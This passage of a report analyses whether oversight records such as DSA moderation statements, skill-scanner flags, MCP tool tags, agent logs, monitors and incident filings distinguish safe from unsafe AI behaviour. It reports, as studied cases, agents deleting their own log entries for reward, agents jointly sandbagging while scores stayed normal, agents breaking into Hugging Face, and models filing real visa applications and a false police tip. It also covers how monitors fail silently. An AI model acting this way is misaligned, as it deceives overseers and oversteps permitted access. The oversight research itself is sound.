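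A weakness of this argument is that its evidence comes mostly from organisations that failed. Many others may have had rushed schedules, ignored warnings and pointless paperwork without suffering a disaster. Without counting them, researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate for these warning signs. Kroll and colleagues do draw on research into organisations with good safety records, but they don't compare matched groups.

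They are more careful about documentation itself, and say that researchers have to study cards and similar tools in use to find out whether these reduce risk. Writing a card might help even if the finished document doesn't distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. For example, an engineer filling in the section on deception might realise that nobody has tested for it. A developer could begin to find out whether cards help by recording the tests it added and the releases it changed or delayed because of one.

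## Mandatory reporting fields and safety tags in large databases

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to file a short standard record, called a statement of reasons, every time they remove a post, hide a video or suspend an account. Since September 2023, the European Commission has collected these statements in a public Transparency Database, which held 2.8 billion of them by January 2024. The statements concern content moderation, not the safety of AI systems, but they are the largest public example of companies filling in standard oversight fields because a law requires it.

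### What a statement of reasons contains

Article 17 of the DSA entitles the affected user to "a clear and specific statement of reasons". As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises it, the statement must identify the restriction, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the options for redress. The platform sends a version without personal data to the database.

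Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, compared the database's template with the law. The template had 33 fields about each decision. Eight were always required, eleven were required under certain conditions, eight were optional, and the documentation was unclear about the other six. The required fields included a category of violation, chosen from a list, and a free-text account of the facts. The optional ones included the language of the post and keywords that narrowed down the category. The template had no field for redress.

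The account of the facts can run to 5,000 characters, but few platforms used the space in 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping used the same template in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok wrote "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram each used two stock sentences, one for content and one for accounts. AliExpress was the exception and gave more specific accounts, such as telling a seller that the brand name on a product was wrong.

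### Eight months around an election

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The statements date from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections in early June.

| Platform | Statements (millions) | Optional fields | Use of the generic category since 2023 |
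|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 646.1 | Never filled | Little change |
| Instagram | 300.8 | Never filled | Up |
| Facebook | 260.2 | Never filled | Up |
| Pinterest | 81.9 | A few, rarely | Little change |
| YouTube | 36.3 | A few, rarely | Well down |
| Snapchat | 2.3 | A few, rarely | Well down |
| X | 0.63 | A few, rarely | Up |
| LinkedIn | 0.29 | Never filled | Up |

(The platform counts add up to only 1.33 billion, so at least one of the published figures is off.)

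Every platform always filled in the required fields. But one category, "scope of platform service", covers everything from age limits and language rules to banned goods and nudity. On average, platforms chose it for 42.68% of statements in the database's first 100 days and 41.04% in the last 100 days of the study.

This problem comes partly from the platforms and partly from the list of categories. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the current list of 17 includes a catch-all category for other violations of the platform's terms, and that two of the catch-all's subcategories, nudity and prohibited goods, overlap with more specific categories. A post that breaks a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so both labels apply and the platform has no rule for choosing between them.

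Tessa and colleagues expected the election to affect the data. They examined the daily number of statements, the delay between a post and its removal, and the sharpest peaks in activity. On most platforms the number of statements grew slightly faster in the weeks after the vote, but the researchers found no meaningful change.

Tessa and colleagues could link only one of the eight most prominent peaks to the election. On September 11, LinkedIn reported a surge of removed comments under the category for negative effects on civic discourse or elections, and the comments were about 45 days old. TikTok had a peak on May 10, when it suspended many accounts, but its labels were too generic for the researchers to tell whether the peak was related to the election.

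They could not determine why so little changed. Platforms may have moderated much as usual, although their own risk reports described special election measures such as dedicated teams. Or their moderation may have changed in ways that didn't appear in the statements, because the categories were too broad, platforms left out details, or preventive measures don't produce statements. There may also have been little election content to remove.

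Facebook's statements show how a field could hide such a change. In Kaushal and colleagues' sample, Facebook gave the same ground, a violation of section 3.2, for every removal for breaking its terms. If Facebook had switched half of its effort from spam to false claims about voting, this field would have been the same.

The study shows that the entries vary little, but it does not measure discrimination. That would require ground truth for each decision, such as whether the removal was justified, and the database contains neither the posts nor any way to look them up. It also has no records for posts that platforms left online, so researchers cannot use it to work out how many harmful posts the platforms missed. A researcher with access to appeals could test discrimination by asking readers to tell upheld removals from overturned ones using only the statements.

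### Calculating how much a field varies

Anyone can check how varied a field's values are from a published table, without ground truth. The usual measure is entropy, calculated by multiplying each value's share of the records by −log₂ of that share and adding up the results.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) includes a table suitable for calculating entropy over the first 100 days. It divides each platform's restrictions into four types: limits on a post's visibility, an account, use of the service, and payments. For YouTube, 98.04% of restrictions were on visibility and 1.96% were on use of the service, so the entropy is 0.9804 × 0.029 + 0.0196 × 5.67, or about 0.14 bits. The maximum for four types is 2 bits. No platform reported a restriction on payments.

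| Platform | Visibility | Account | Service | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 71.44% | 6.58% | 21.98% | 1.09 |
| Instagram | 44.11% | 55.89% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Facebook | 42.87% | 57.13% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Snapchat | 80.15% | 19.85% | 0 | 0.72 |
| TikTok | 98.30% | 1.15% | 0.55% | 0.14 |
| YouTube | 98.04% | 0 | 1.96% | 0.14 |
| LinkedIn | 99.77% | 0 | 0.23% | 0.02 |
| Pinterest | 99.95% | Above 0 | 0.04% | 0.01 |

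Facebook gave the same ground for every removal in the November sample, so the field had an entropy of zero and no reader could have used it to tell one removal from another.

A low entropy above zero is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how rare unsafe cases are. A field can't remove more uncertainty about whether a case is unsafe than its own entropy. If 1% of cases are unsafe, that uncertainty is 0.081 bits, and a field that varied as little as LinkedIn's could remove at most 29% of it. If half the cases were unsafe, it could remove at most about 2%. A field that marked exactly the right 1% of cases "unsafe" would be perfect with an entropy of only 0.081 bits, but an auditor who discarded every field with 99% identical entries would discard it too.

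Calculating entropy separately for each company is also important. Facebook always cited section 3.2 of its terms, and Instagram always cited a section on how people can't use Instagram. Pooling equal numbers of their statements would give the field an entropy of one bit, all of it from the difference in platform. Pooling publishers also affects the figures for safety tags on Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools. In Trofimov and Novikov's count, the most common combination of tags covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% after they left out a single publisher.

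High entropy doesn't show that a field is useful, or even true. X has the most varied entries in the table, but Trujillo and colleagues found its statements the least consistent. X reported no automation in its statements, but in its transparency report it attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts to automation. In the statements, X also claimed to have acted on every item on the day it appeared, without automated help, which is very implausible. X wrote both the statements and the report, so comparing them can expose a contradiction but can't establish which is right. A year later, Tessa and colleagues found the same pattern in X's statements.

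### Scanner results in a registry of agent skills

Researchers have compared some tags on AI components with an outside judgment. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is the public registry where people share "skills" for it. A skill is mainly a text file of instructions for the agent, which often involve running commands or using the network.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the 65,175 skills listed in June 2026. Nearly all had a named owner (99.82%) and at least one automated review status (99.51%), but 77.86% had no user stars or comments. No skill had a "pending review" flag, so that field could not distinguish one skill from another (zero entropy).

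None of the seven features tested, including downloads, stars, number of versions and number of files, was consistently related across time periods to whether a skill stayed in the registry. Skills with more downloads were less likely to stay in the March data and more likely to stay in the June data. The test measured whether skills stayed in the registry, not whether they were safe, and 97.5% of the June skills were still there in July.

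The registry also shows results from three security scanners: an AI model, a program that analyses the files without running them, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many security products. All three had results for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. OpenClaw's security team had also found little overlap. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) reports the team's finding that 81.9% of flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner.

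Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanner results. They discussed the cases where they differed and decided that 69 skills raised a definite concern that deserved human review. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| Scanner | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
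|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 61% | 19% | 71% |
| File analysis | 22% | 5% | 59% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 55% |

This measures discrimination, with the reviewers' judgment as ground truth. It also shows that the variety check can miss poor discrimination. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of skills in the registry, which gives its result an entropy of about 0.4 bits, more than the 0.31 bits of field B, the earlier example of a good log field. But VirusTotal did little better than guessing, while field B had a balanced accuracy of 77.5%.

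Combining the scanners doesn't help much either. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, the reviewers would still have flagged 24%. The published rates imply that flagging every skill that any scanner flagged would give a hit rate of about 65%, only slightly above the AI model's 61%, and a false-alarm rate of about 31%. Balanced accuracy would be 67%, lower than for the AI model alone.

The pool is a small and unusual part of the registry because it includes only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. A flagged skill needed a closer look but was not necessarily malicious. The reviewers read the skills without running them, so they could have missed harm that appears only when an agent follows the instructions.

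That last problem may be common. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company with its own system for controlling agents' actions, let an agent follow the documentation of 39 skills in an isolated environment. Only two of the 144 commands it ran appeared word for word in the documentation. For 34.7% of the commands, the type of consequence didn't appear in any of the documentation's code examples. They tested only one agent, but the result suggests that even someone who reads a skill carefully may predict poorly what an agent will do with it.

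### Declared permissions and tool tags

Skills can also list the permissions they need. A phone app can't use the camera unless it has asked for permission, but according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the permission field for agent skills restricts nothing, and a skill can reach far more than it lists. The field is therefore reliable only if the skill's author is honest and careful.

MCP's safety tags have the same weakness, and many tools have none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sampled 1,856 tools and found that all had the three required fields but only 325 used the optional tags, a pattern similar to that in the platforms' statements of reasons. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out that the official MCP registry's format has no place for descriptions of individual tools, so someone who consults only the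 registry won't see any tags.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the tags against the tools' source code. They took 1,000 code repositories from the registry and used software to pick out tools that might be destructive, such as those with "delete" or "send" in their names. Two AI models then read the code of 366 of these tools, and a third settled disagreements. The models judged 269 to be destructive, meaning they could irreversibly delete data, send messages, spend money or run arbitrary commands. Two people checked a sample of 60 and mostly agreed, though they considered some of the "destructive" actions reversible or harmless.

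After correcting for destructive tools the software missed, Yao and colleagues estimated that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive tag nor a confirmation step, and that 20% had only the tag. The remaining 10% had some kind of confirmation, with or without the tag. Relying on the tag alone would therefore catch 20% to 30% of destructive tools. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the 70% figure is 43% to 88%.

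A more cautious reader could follow the MCP standard, which treats an untagged tool as destructive, and flag every tool not tagged as read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every application asked the user before running such tools, only about 5% of the destructive tools their software identified would still run without approval, because they were wrongly tagged as safe. Including the destructive tools the software missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. But users would also have to approve about 82% of the tools that looked suspicious but weren't destructive.

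For the tools the software picked out, this amounts to a hit rate of about 95%, a false-alarm rate of about 82% and a balanced accuracy of about 56%. The tags would probably do better on a wider range of tools. The harmless ones in this comparison all had something alarming about them, and a tool that only lists files is easier to tag correctly.

Better tags would change little unless applications also used them. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits that connect AI models to MCP tools. In 39 of them, a "destructive" tag did not affect whether the user had to approve the action.

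## Logs from running AI systems

An auditor might test field B, the useful log field from earlier, in January and find that it escalates 60% of unsafe actions and 5% of safe ones. Those rates may no longer hold by June. A crash can delete the entries for some actions. The monitor that fills in the field can stop while the software keeps entering "normal" by default, which makes the log look like that of a company with no problems. A new version of the agent can also cause harm in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

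### Actions that never reach the log

Ordinary software faults can keep actions out of a log. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes such a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Until Microsoft fixed it, the audit log did not record some file access through the assistant.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether a log stays complete when the system around it breaks. The software decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead and stores each decision in a hash chain before returning it. In 65 runs, Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected or slowed its components, or filled its storage. Another five runs had no induced faults. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the log.

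Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry slightly before it was safely stored. When Shaw killed the database in five runs, the log now lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run. All five hash chains still verified, because the lost entries were the newest and their loss only made the chains shorter. Shaw found the missing entries by comparing the log with the clients' own records of the decisions they had received.

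If an agent overloads and crashes the database by deleting records in bulk, the seven lost entries could be the ones an investigator needs.

Faults can also leave entries for actions that never happened. The log in the 70 runs contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the two-second limit, by which time a cautious client would have refused the action. An auditor who reads "allowed" as "done" would count these as completed actions. The safer design also limits speed, as one customer could sustain only about 58 decisions per second on Shaw's laptop. The product's default setting lets an action run without a decision if the software doesn't respond, though it leaves a marker.

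### Estimating what no log recorded

An auditor can sometimes compare two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both. The method, called capture-recapture, is best known for its use in counting wild animals. Suppose an agent's log has 80 actions, the log of a gateway that its requests pass through has 60, and 48 actions are in both. The gateway's log has 48 of the agent's 80 actions, or 60%. If the two logs miss actions independently, the gateway's log should have about 60% of all actions, so its 60 entries suggest a total of about 100. The two logs together have 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions, which leaves about 8 in neither.

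The estimate depends heavily on the two logs being independent. If the agent took another 100 actions during an outage that stopped both logs, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, so the estimate would still be 100 even though the true total was 200.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tried the method on logs that lose entries through real faults. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run, while a separate ledger kept the true count. Partway through each run, Theodoro shut down the relays for two telemetry logs (automatic reports of activity) for 15 to 45 seconds. One log came from the sending side and the other from the receiving side.

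A third record, the end state, consisted of the data and outgoing messages left at the end of the run. It missed about two-fifths of the actions, because later actions had overwritten or undone them, but it didn't depend on the relays. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in none of the three records.

Theodoro estimated the number of actions by comparing those found in either telemetry log with those visible in the end state, and gave each estimate a 95% interval. Theodoro chose the method and a 90% pass mark before the runs. In the 277 runs that passed the technical checks, the interval contained the true count 269 times (97%), and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro set aside another 23 runs, mostly made when the laptop had gone to sleep or was running on battery. If all of those count as failures, the rate falls to 90%, which is too close to the pass mark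 to tell whether the method meets it.

With the two telemetry logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both relays had gone down together, as in the outage example. In a smaller set of runs, Theodoro gave each relay its own outage and also shut down one of the two programs permanently. The interval from the telemetry logs alone contained the true count in 9 of these 51 runs, which is better but still poor. Because shutting down the program also changed the runs, they don't show how much separate outages help.

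Theodoro gives six conditions for relying on the estimate. Most of the evidence for them comes from four earlier studies, in which Theodoro took complete logs of live agents and simulated the losses.

| Condition | What Theodoro tried instead | Intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|---|
| No shared counter numbers every action (if one does, use it) | Counting gaps in the request numbers of each session | 12% |
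| Entries for the same action can be matched exactly | Matching entries by what the action did | 89% and 40%, in two environments |
| At least two logs list every action separately, and neither loses a batch as a unit | Logs that recorded a batch of actions as one entry | 76% |
| | Logs that lost all the entries for a batch together | 34% to 61% |
| One record is of a different kind | Telemetry logs alone | 4% |
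| Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest | 20% more loss among actions that the end state can't show | 19% |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | Losing 12 actions in a row, with an ordinary interval | 56% |

The last two rows were not part of the registered plans. The first row differs slightly from the others because a trustworthy counter makes the estimate unnecessary. It shows that the partial numbering available in this setup was a poor substitute for such a counter.

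The estimates looked normal even when they were wrong. With 20% extra loss among the invisible actions, the intervals were barely wider than usual, but four out of five did not contain the true count. An auditor therefore has to check the conditions by studying the system's design, including which routes an action can take and which components can fail together.

That is harder if the agent may be the problem. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward. An agent that deletes the entry for a harmful action and cleans up the end state deliberately violates the visibility condition, and Theodoro's live test included no such agent. The estimate can provide the total used to calculate the action coverage rate, but it can't identify the missing actions or show whether any of them was unsafe.

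### Monitors that stop working

A log can record every action and still become useless because the monitor behind it has stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. The filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

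*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own account, explains that a setting intended for internal tests had turned off both the blocking and the tags that would have marked suspicious exchanges for review. Dangerous and harmless exchanges therefore both went untagged. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it later searched them with an AI model and had 62 of the flagged ones checked by hand. It found no misuse that had given anyone usable help. This is a good argument for keeping the full text of conversations as well as the tags.

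The same commentary describes a research project in which several AI agents decided to hold back effort and recorded the decision in a shared notebook. Their automated scores stayed normal. Someone read the notebook three days later, after noticing that progress was slow.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal AI assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks reported no problem during most of the incidents. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the study can't show how many others the checks prevented.

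A mismatch in field names caused 67 of the checks to run empty code for months and pass every time. In another incident, macOS blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate a failed backup. The tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded this as normal because the result would have been the same if there had been no problems.

Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place at the time would not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

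In the incidents that worried Wu most, an AI model turned an error into believable text. In one, error messages got into the notes the assistant was summarising, and it sent its owner an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face that never happened.

### An automated observer and its own failures

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports an attempt to have a program do part of the owner's reading. Once a day, the program checks the assistant's output against five rules, each based on past incidents. One rule flags error codes in text meant for the user, and another flags confident claims that rest on blogs or social media. When a rule matches, an AI judge examines the text. The program drops the finding unless the judge quotes its evidence word for word.

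Wu first counted how many past incidents the observer could have seen. Of 24 incidents, only 3 were fully visible in the output it reads, and 5 were partly visible. The other 16 left no trace in that output. For example, a job that never runs produces no text.

Wu then tested the rules, without the judge, on 14 texts. The rules flagged all six texts from known failures and none of the four sound ones. They missed the other four, which contained kinds of false claims that no rule covered, such as an invented conference acceptance.

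To check that the rules worked, Wu planted faults in the observer by switching off the one rule that each known case depended on. The observer then missed all six cases. This test would have revealed the 67 empty checks immediately, because switching them off would have changed nothing. But the rules came from these same incidents, so the six-out-of-six result doesn't predict how the observer will handle a new kind of failure. The zero-out-of-four result is a better guide, although with so few cases the true hit rate could be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence).

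Wu pre-registered the deployment, committing to the rules for judging it before seeing the data. The observer first ran in a trial mode, where its findings did not affect quality scores or alerts. Its first run produced a false alarm that would have recurred daily, because it misclassified repeated star ratings as filler text. Wu corrected this, and the observer produced no findings over the next 26 days. It then went live and flagged nothing in 12 recorded days. Wu reports the live precision as undefined because the rules did not allow reporting it as perfect.

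Twelve days without a finding could mean that there was nothing to find or that the observer missed problems. Later events suggest that it missed some. On August 18, the owner noticed that a routine digest contained a made-up credibility label and rated a social-media source too highly. The observer had missed both errors, and Wu added a sixth rule the same day. By October 5, there had been another 56 daily records without a finding.

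During the study, the observer also had ten silent failures of its own:

| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| For five days, it scanned three disabled jobs and never shared its scores | Its report mentioned an old warning, and a person followed this up |
| It read only part of a long text and reported that the text was cut off | A person checked the original |
| Practice runs wrote to the real scores and status | Audit of the observer |
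| For about two months, its tests added invented failures to its real score history | Data check before going live |
| The setting for live mode could not reach the program | Check before going live |
| On its first live day, findings did not affect scores, although the report claimed they did | Audit on that day |
| It displayed the judge's confidence that a text was fine as confidence that it was bad | Same audit |
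| If saving a report failed, it would still log "ok" | Same series of audits |
| It twice reported that a working filter for duplicates was failing | A person read its reports sceptically |
| It didn't recognise several failure codes, so a day of total failure would have counted as clean | Later code audit |

The observer caught none of the ten faults during ordinary operation, although the old warning in its report helped a person find one. Two of the faults would have made its log record a lost report or a total failure with the same entry as a good day.

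Audits of the wider system in August and September found more checks like this. A program for verifying an audit log returned "ok" if the whole log had been deleted. A scan for leaked credentials printed "no leaks" even when it couldn't run. An alert for the loss of all AI models searched for a phrase that the monitored program never wrote, and the alert's test passed only because the test supplied the phrase. The auditors found these problems by asking what each check would report if what it checked had already failed. Anyone who relies on a log could ask the same about the monitor that produced it.

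Wu designed the assistant and the observer, built them with Claude's help, and judged the results, so it would be valuable for someone else to repeat the work on another system.

### When the system or its users change

A log entry can lose its meaning even if every entry arrives and every monitor runs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) studies whether software can detect this without ground truth. Lenders may lack ground truth for 12 to 36 months while they wait to learn whether a borrower will repay.

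Solozobov studied 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then tracked how much later loans differed from them. Four measures covered the applicants' details, the model's scores, its uncertainty and its confidence. The first two used the population stability index, which is 0 when a distribution hasn't changed and 0.42 when a 50–50 split becomes 80–20. The study's alarm went off above 0.25.

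Solozobov then damaged the data from 2009 onward in three ways and compared each version with the undamaged data:

| Injected decay | Rise in the index for applicants' details | Rise in the index for scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in income, debt and credit use | Up to 1.84 | Up to 0.92 |
| The same noise, plus up to 20% of outcomes reversed | Up to 1.84 | Up to 0.92 |
| Only outcomes reversed, up to 25% | 0 | 0 |

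The zeros were certain in advance, as Solozobov acknowledges, because the measures never use the outcomes. The same limit applies to any monitor that uses only the inputs and the model's predictions. If applicants look the same as before but start defaulting for new reasons, the monitor can't detect the change until the outcomes arrive.

The combined alarm also reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there, even with no injected decay, because borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade. Adding noise changed the combined score in only one year out of ten. The separate measures responded more, but Solozobov saw this by comparing them with an undamaged copy, which a real lender wouldn't have.

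The stability index can miss a similar failure in logs of agents' actions, especially when unsafe actions are rare. If a new version of an agent causes harm in unfamiliar ways, field B might escalate only 5% of its unsafe actions instead of 60%. With 100 unsafe actions out of 10,000, total escalations would fall from 555 to 500. The stability index would be about 0.0006, far below the alarm level of 0.25, even though the field would be useless because it would escalate 5% of safe and unsafe actions alike.

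Real crashes, outages and deployments reveal faults that a test on stored logs would miss, but the studies here cover very few systems. Shaw and Theodoro each used one laptop, and Wu studied one assistant. The studies also include few confirmed unsafe cases. Shaw and Theodoro didn't classify actions as safe or unsafe, and the observer's live period produced only a handful of known misleading digests. None of the studies measured how quickly a working log stops being useful for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

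A company could start measuring this for its own log by regularly adding seeded cases. If field B is working, the chance that it misses five planted unsafe actions in a row is 0.4^5, or about 1%. Planting five a week would reveal a monitor that had stopped working within about a week, whereas Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months.

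## Incident reports and the records behind them

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors in public filings about material risks and events, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company can be liable for misleading statements in these filings. They are one of the few places where a company may have to mention that its AI has caused harm.

### AI incidents in company filings

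In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a peer-reviewed study, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often it does. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media coverage. They matched 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies and searched the reports those companies filed in the 12 months after each incident.

| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
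|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Two of the four specific mentions involved large sums. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving unit, Cruise. Most of the other mentions resulted from lawsuits or official investigations. The missing incidents don't show that companies broke the law. Many were probably too small to matter to investors, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents.

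The general warnings are nearly useless for finding out whether something went wrong. Suppose a carmaker warns in every annual report that its driver-assistance software may cause accidents. The warning appears whether or not there was a serious accident that year, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In Chincholikar and Chawla's study, filings contained a general warning or something more specific after 285 of the 307 incidents (93%). The study had no filings from incident-free years for comparison, but if, hypothetically, 90% of those also contained one or the other, the ratio would be 1.03. Filings from incident-free years would be hard to find for the largest companies, since Alphabet had 86 of the incidents and Meta had 81.

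A filing that names an incident is very strong evidence that it happened, since companies have no reason to report accidents that didn't happen. But such filings are rare, so a reader who relied on them would have a hit rate of 1.3% and, assuming no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 50.7%.

Filings also don't clearly separate serious incidents from minor ones. Companies mentioned the incident or its legal consequences in 2 of the 42 severe cases (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 cases in the mildest group (1.9%). With so few mentions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

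General warnings may be more useful for comparing companies, if those that use AI in riskier ways are more likely to include them. They become less useful for this as more companies include them. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. In cybersecurity, earlier studies had found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include warnings regardless of their exposure.

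### Warnings about the wrong kind of harm

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) describe that change in cybersecurity warnings and examine whether companies warn about the kinds of AI harm that later occur. They sorted 1,901 incidents and the warnings in company filings into 24 types of risk. For 45% of the incidents, the company had already warned about that type of risk. For another 5% it warned only afterwards, and for half it never warned.

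Filings included the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not warn of that type of risk in its filings before or after the drop.

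Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, and 45% of incidents still matched an earlier warning. That result was almost certain, because a company keeps the same risk types and nearly the same filings after the shuffle. The check is more useful for comparing kinds of harm. After shuffling, 29% of the harms to society matched an earlier warning, compared with 1% in the unshuffled data, so the gap isn't simply due to which companies and years had those incidents.

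Measuring discrimination would also require counting the warnings that were not followed by an incident. The data that Allmendinger and colleagues released should allow this. A researcher could group each combination of company, year and type of risk by whether the database has a matching incident, then divide the warning rate in the group with incidents by the rate in the group without. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that companies warn about the risks they really have.

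Comparing a company's filings from before and after an incident doesn't help much either. For 845 incidents, the company warned about the risk type both before and after. It left the passage unchanged after 45% of these incidents, and after another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. The new wording referred to the technology, product or harm involved after only 2.7% of them.

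### A break-in below the reporting threshold

Governments can also require developers to report incidents directly. The law then sets a decision criterion by specifying how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. California's SB 53 law requires developers of the most advanced models to report some safety incidents, but Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". A regulator who saw only mandatory reports could not have distinguished July from a month without a break-in.

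GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, uses this case to argue that current rules are too weak. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The public found out because the companies chose to disclose what had happened. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

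GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for rules on which data developers must keep, better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports of both serious and trivial incidents, so the reports would need enough detail for a regulator to tell them apart.

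OpenAI has also asked California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a broader definition in voluntary US federal guidance from October. That definition covers any significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that compromises its operator's controls, even if it affects no one outside the company.

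The two definitions would probably treat one of Anthropic's recent incidents differently. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real website. Hoefer thinks this looks like an incident under the federal guidance. It would probably fall outside OpenAI's definition, since the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

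Reporting deadlines also vary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, lists a 72-hour limit under New York's RAISE Act and limits that depend on severity in California and the EU. No deadline helps while the developer doesn't know about the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September.

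Regulators may struggle to compare the incident reports they receive. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that AI incident reports have no common standard and argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

### Missing fields in incident databases

Public databases cover many more incidents than mandatory reports do, but their records often lack the fields needed to sort the incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla had outside severity ratings for only 40 of their 307 incidents and had to rate the rest themselves.

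| Missing information | Records affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable organization | 398 of 1,389 | 29% |
| An outside severity rating | 267 of 307 | 87% |
| The date when the harm began | 4,725 of 9,001 | 52% |
| Who provided or deployed the AI, in incidents of deliberate misuse | 1,706 of 3,828 | 45% |

The first two rows come from Chincholikar and Chawla, and the other two from Allmendinger and colleagues, who combined three databases. The missing dates make it hard to measure how long an incident went unnoticed. The date a record entered the database is a poor substitute. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, some about earlier events.

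Coders mostly agree about the information the records contain. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, two Claude models labelled the same sample of incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.66 to 0.84 for which organization had deployed the AI. But both models read the same records and news articles, so if an article named the wrong company, both could give the same wrong answer.

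In the other study, the coders agreed less on a small but important group of incidents. The first coder classed three incidents as mentioned only through a legal consequence, and a second coder disagreed about all three. Chincholikar and Chawla therefore treat the four specific mentions as their main result.

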